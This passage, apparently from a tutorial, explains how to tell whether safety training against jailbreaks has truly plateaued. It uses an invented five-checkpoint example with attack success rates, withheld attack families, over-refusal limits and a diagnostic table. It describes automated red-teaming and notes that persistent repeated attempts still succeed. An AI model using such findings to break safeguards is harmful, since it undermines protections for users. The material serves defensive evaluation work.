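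Many fuzzers use earlier results to choose new inputs, so the chance of finding a particular error can rise over time. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk for such fuzzers, so testers who trust these estimators may stop orders of magnitude too soon.

An automated attacker's prompts can also become less varied over time. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the variety of an attacker's prompts shrank by more than a third within 12 rounds, though part of the decline came from changes in prompt length. The attacker's success rate stayed above its starting level. A fall in the number of new attack types could therefore mean that the attacker is repeating itself. The Good–Turing estimate is still useful for deciding when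 to switch search methods, but it can't show that a model is safe from a better search.

### An invented example with five checkpoints

In an invented example, a developer saves five checkpoints, doubling the number of safety examples each time. The standard test consists of one attempt at each of 200 disguised requests, scored by an automated judge. The developer later builds a test with 2,000 requests, in which people confirm every success.

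| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Standard test, ASR | 12% | 6.5% | 4% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Larger test, ASR@1 | 11.5% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Larger test, ASR@100 | 60% | 48% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Withheld families, ASR@100 | 50% | 41% | 37% | 34% | 33% |
| Over-refusal | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

On the standard test, training seems to stop helping after C3. Before investigating, the developer limits the attacker to sending prompts, with up to 100 attempts per request, and requires the model to refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The developer also sets the margin at 0.5 points for ASR@1 and 3 points for ASR@100.

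To check whether the test can register a difference, the developer runs it on another company's model that is known to be much harder to break. That model also scores 3.5%. People then read the seven answers from C5 that the judge flagged and find that only one attack really succeeded. The flat score therefore doesn't show whether robustness has stopped improving, so the developer builds the larger test.

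With one attempt per request, attacks on the larger test succeed on 28 requests at C3 and 21 at C5, including 14 that succeed at both. The improvement is 0.35 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.73. The interval includes zero, so the improvement isn't significant, but it also extends past the 0.5-point margin, so the test doesn't show that the checkpoints are equivalent. Settling whether the checkpoints differ would take about 3,600 requests.

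With 100 attempts, the attack success rate (ASR@100) falls from 39% at C3 to 25% at C5, far more than the margin, and over-refusal stays within its limit. Training was still making progress that the standard score did not show. The developer also fits both curves to the first four checkpoints. The best-fitting value for the curve's limit is zero, so the curves coincide and predict 25% at C5, which matches the test result.

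More of the same data is still helping against familiar attacks but has practically stopped helping against withheld attack families. For the withheld families, the curve without a limit predicts 29% at C5 and the curve with a limit predicts 33%. The measured value is 33%, with a standard error of about 1 point, although the predictions have errors of their own. The change from C4 to C5 has a 90% interval from −0.2 to 2.2 points, which lies inside the 3-point margin.

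To check whether the result is specific to one run, the developer repeats the training twice with the examples in a different order. Both findings hold up. ASR@100 on familiar attacks falls by 12 and 15 points between C3 and C5, and the withheld families end at 32% and 35%.

To test whether other data would help, the developer returns to C3 and trains two branches on 12,000 extra examples each, the same number that separates C3 from C5. The first branch uses examples chosen because the model got them wrong. Its ASR on withheld families falls to 31%, but over-refusal rises to 7%, which is over the limit. The second uses examples from four new attack families, none of which are withheld families. Its ASR falls to 19%, with over-refusal at 4%, and a repeat of this branch gives an ASR of 21%.

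The developer therefore keeps fine-tuning but changes the data. This choice relied on the withheld attack families, so the final evaluation needs families that nobody has used yet.

### From results to next steps

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| The score is flat, and a model known to be stronger gets the same score | Measurement ceiling | Fix the judge or the prompts, add stronger attacks and score the old checkpoints again |
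| The difference isn't significant, but its interval extends past the margin | Too few requests | Test more requests and leave the question open until then |
| ASR@1 is flat, but ASR@100 falls | Typical requests are improving while a few weak ones still fail | Continue training and add examples like the weak requests |
| ASR@1 falls, but ASR@100 stays near 100% | Weak requests are improving, but persistent attackers still succeed | Train against repeated attempts, or limit attempts if the model is hosted |
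| The ASR is flat, but many individual requests change | Gains and losses cancel out | Examine the requests that newly fail and correct the data |
| The ASR falls on familiar attacks but not on withheld ones | The training data covers too few kinds of attack | Add new attack families and withhold different ones for testing |
| The ASR falls, but over-refusal exceeds its limit | The model refuses anything that looks suspicious | Add harmless lookalikes and compare again |
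| The gain appears in one training run but not in others | Chance variation between runs | Train each recipe several times and compare averages |
| The gain appears after refusal training but disappears after later stages | Later training erases it | Change the data in the later stages |
| The search finds few new attacks, and its prompts become more alike | The attacker has run out of ideas | Use a different attacker or human red-teamers |
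| Checkpoints are equivalent at every budget, on familiar and withheld attacks and in repeated runs, and different data doesn't help | True plateau for this training method | Change the training method or add safeguards outside the model |
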